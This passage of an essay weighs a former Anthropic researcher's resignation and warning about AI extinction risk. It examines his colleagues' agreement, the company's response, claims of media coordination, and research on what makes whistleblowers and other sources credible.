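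If Coxon already expected disaster before he joined the labs, his resignation tells outsiders less about them. He might have quit in alarm whether the labs were careful or careless, and evidence that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's mind. But Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt, and an earlier worry doesn't make a specific observation false. Coxon also evidently remained as worried after three years inside two labs, where he had plenty of opportunity to become less so.

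### The colleagues who agreed with him

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who leads an oversight team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

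These statements are in some ways better evidence than the resignation. Hubinger says there is no plan, and because he runs the relevant work, he has the access and competence to know. He was also speaking against his employer's interest, a few weeks before a possible share sale, while he still had a job to lose.

Hubinger's and Marks's statements confirm less than many readers assumed. Both men know their own beliefs very well and their colleagues' fairly well, so it's reasonable to accept that many people building AI take the risk of extinction seriously. Neither said that Anthropic was skipping safety steps. Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, reports that Hubinger thought the risk from current models remained low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

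Their agreement is weaker evidence that their fear is justified than it seems. Anthropic has always presented itself as the cautious lab, so it attracts people who are already worried, and they then discuss the subject with each other every day. The views of three worried people from such a company are therefore closer to one shared opinion than to three independent ones.

One way to check an insider's estimate is to ask researchers who don't work at the labs. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is similar, but it covers a single decade, while the survey set no deadline. He is therefore considerably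 more alarmed than the typical respondent, or at least expects the danger much sooner. The comparison can't show whether this is because he knows more, having seen four more years of progress from the inside, or because the labs select and encourage worried people.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, accepts that the insiders are sincere but rejects their forecast. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave to run unsupervised for days, and that the companies could stop building them. He guesses that they keep building them because an ideology of salvation through technology has influenced their leaders and many of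 their staff. Even if he is right about their motives, that doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, so readers have to judge separately his argument about what the agents can do.

### How Anthropic responded

In the response Koopman reports, Anthropic did not dispute any of Coxon's specific claims. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards.

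Any lab would say the first part of this. The policy is better evidence because outsiders can read it, but The Next Web had already reported that Anthropic dropped one of its unilateral commitments in February 2026.

On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo argues, fairly, that Amodei agreed only with the diagnosis. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei's essay of the day before said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Agreeing with a popular critic on television certainly commits the speaker to little, but it was too early on the day of the interview for paddo to claim that the agreement "changed nothing".

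### The charge of coordination

Critics soon accused Coxon of taking part in an organised campaign. The claim has several parts, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

Coxon's contact with the press is well established. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. Three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo calls this an ordinary embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time.

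Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, reached a similar view in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*. He considers Coxon genuine and well-intentioned, and describes the episode as "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He guesses that Coxon told safety advocates about his plan beforehand and asked them to spread the news. Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out on the same day, which made the episode look better planned than it may have been. Lambert doubts there was a grand plan mainly because nobody involved, including Coxon, seems to have expected such an enormous audience.

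The claim that a publicity firm was booking Coxon's interviews comes from unnamed sources cited by the news outlet Pirate Wires in a post on X on 24 September. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the post on a discussion forum. The firm, DEY., represents several prominent people in AI safety. One source said it had also booked interviews in advance for one of them, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires contrasted this with Coxon's earlier statement that he was not working with any third-party organisation, and included no further reply from him.

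Whether Coxon's statement was misleading depends on the dates. Someone who suddenly has a hundred million readers might well hire help with inquiries, and if Coxon did so after making his statement, it could have been true at the time. If DEY. was already working for him on 8 September, the statement was misleading. The booking for Soares, if it happened, would show that the firm knew about the announcement in advance, but not that Coxon was its client. A contract or a few dated emails could settle the question.

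A false denial about who booked his interviews would be a good reason to trust Coxon less when he describes his own conduct. It would have little effect on the claims that other people confirmed, such as the one about Hubinger's beliefs, which Hubinger knows firsthand.

Coordination matters more for interpreting the size of the response. Lichtenberg describes research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A few well-timed early posts can help start one. Cascades can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

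Lambert's criticism of the forecast is more substantial than the charge of coordination. He thinks many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He concedes that many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right, which Goldman would count in their favour. But he argues that AI's gains in mathematics and programming won't carry over to everything else, and that people and computing budgets will remain bottlenecks when AI helps to build its successors. In November, after Lambert's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. This suggests that the gains are larger than he expected, though it doesn't show that they will keep compounding.

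Lambert also has something at stake. He writes that he feels exposed as a supporter of open models, because alarm about AI could lead governments to restrict them. As with Coxon's shares, that is a reason to check his argument, but not a good reason to ignore it.

### Experiments on who gets believed

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a former AI lab employee more than an outsider who makes the same claim, or whether giving up equity affects the employee's credibility. Research on whistleblowing in other industries is the closest substitute, but it mostly examines why people report wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards.

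Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), after screening out cases that looked frivolous. Employees brought 17% of the frauds to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Whistleblowing therefore normally does enough harm to an employee's career to be a meaningful sign of sincerity.

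In the same study, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those elsewhere. The economists attributed much of the gap to a federal law that often applies in health care and pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. If they are right, people who hope for a reward can still report serious cases, so a financial motive alone is a bad reason to dismiss a report.

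Direct evidence about belief comes from research on persuasion, and none of that research is about whistleblowers. Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell (1993) reviewed 114 studies of how the source of a message affects its audience. Presenting the source as an expert had the largest effect, explaining about 16% of the variation in people's responses on average. That average includes only statistically significant results, so the true figure is probably lower.

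Suspicion of a source can lead people to discount good evidence. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to American doctors, 269 of whom responded. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the trial's funder as when it named the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors marked down rigorous industry-funded trials as well as weak ones. OpenAI's remark that some of its critics worked for Anthropic could similarly lead readers to discount those critics' evidence, even where it is good.

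The closest test of how sacrifice affects persuasion is a 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues of a solar campaign in 58 Connecticut towns, where volunteer organisers encouraged their neighbours to install panels. Organisers who had installed panels themselves through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't. Further experiments suggested that people took the organisers' own panels as evidence that the organisers believed in solar power. Quitting a lab over the danger one warns about may persuade people in the same way, although the organisers benefited financially from their choice through cheaper electricity, whereas Coxon got no shares.

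All these studies measure what persuades an audience, which is different from what should persuade it. A sacrifice makes people more likely to believe a warning, whether or not the warning is correct.

### Questions to ask about an insider's statement

- Did the person see this, hear it from someone else, work it out, or predict it?
- Did they work on this particular subject, and how long ago?
- Would they probably have said the same thing if it weren't true?
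- What did speaking cost them, and what could they gain from it?
- Do the people who agree have evidence of their own, or are they endorsing the same account?
- How many others could have spoken, and what might have kept them quiet?
- Which document or log would settle the question, and who could release it?
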